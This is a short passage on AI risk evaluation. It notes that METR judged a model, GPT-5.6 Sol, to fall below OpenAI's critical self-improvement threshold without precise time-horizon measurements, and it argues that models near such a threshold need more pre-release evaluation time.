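Risk decisions don't always require precise measurements, however. METR (2026) had no reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, but concluded that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Rough evidence was enough because METR thought Sol was not far ahead of existing models. It would not be enough for a model close to the threshold, where horizons of 11 and 270 hours could lead to opposite decisions. The evaluator would then need the extra weeks before release, which only the developer, or a government with the power to stop the launch, can provide.
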